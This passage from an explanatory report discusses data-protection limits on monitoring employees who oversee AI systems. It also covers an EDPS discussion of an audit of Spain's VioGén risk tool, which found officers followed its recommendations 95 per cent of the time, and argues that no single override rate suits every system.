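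Data-protection law applies as soon as a company stores probe results about identifiable employees. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for the monitoring. It must tell staff what it collects and collect no more than that purpose requires. If it gathered the results to improve a display, it would struggle to justify using them later in a disciplinary case. National employment law may impose further limits. Mitchell and colleagues, who favour monitoring the quality of oversight, accept that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

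None of these laws prescribes an override rate, and neither does the EDPS paper, which offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS discusses an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95 per cent of the time. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independently officers were judging. It calls for standard ways of measuring oversight but doesn't suggest that 95 per cent is too high. No single rate could suit every system, because the appropriate rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well people can recognise its errors.
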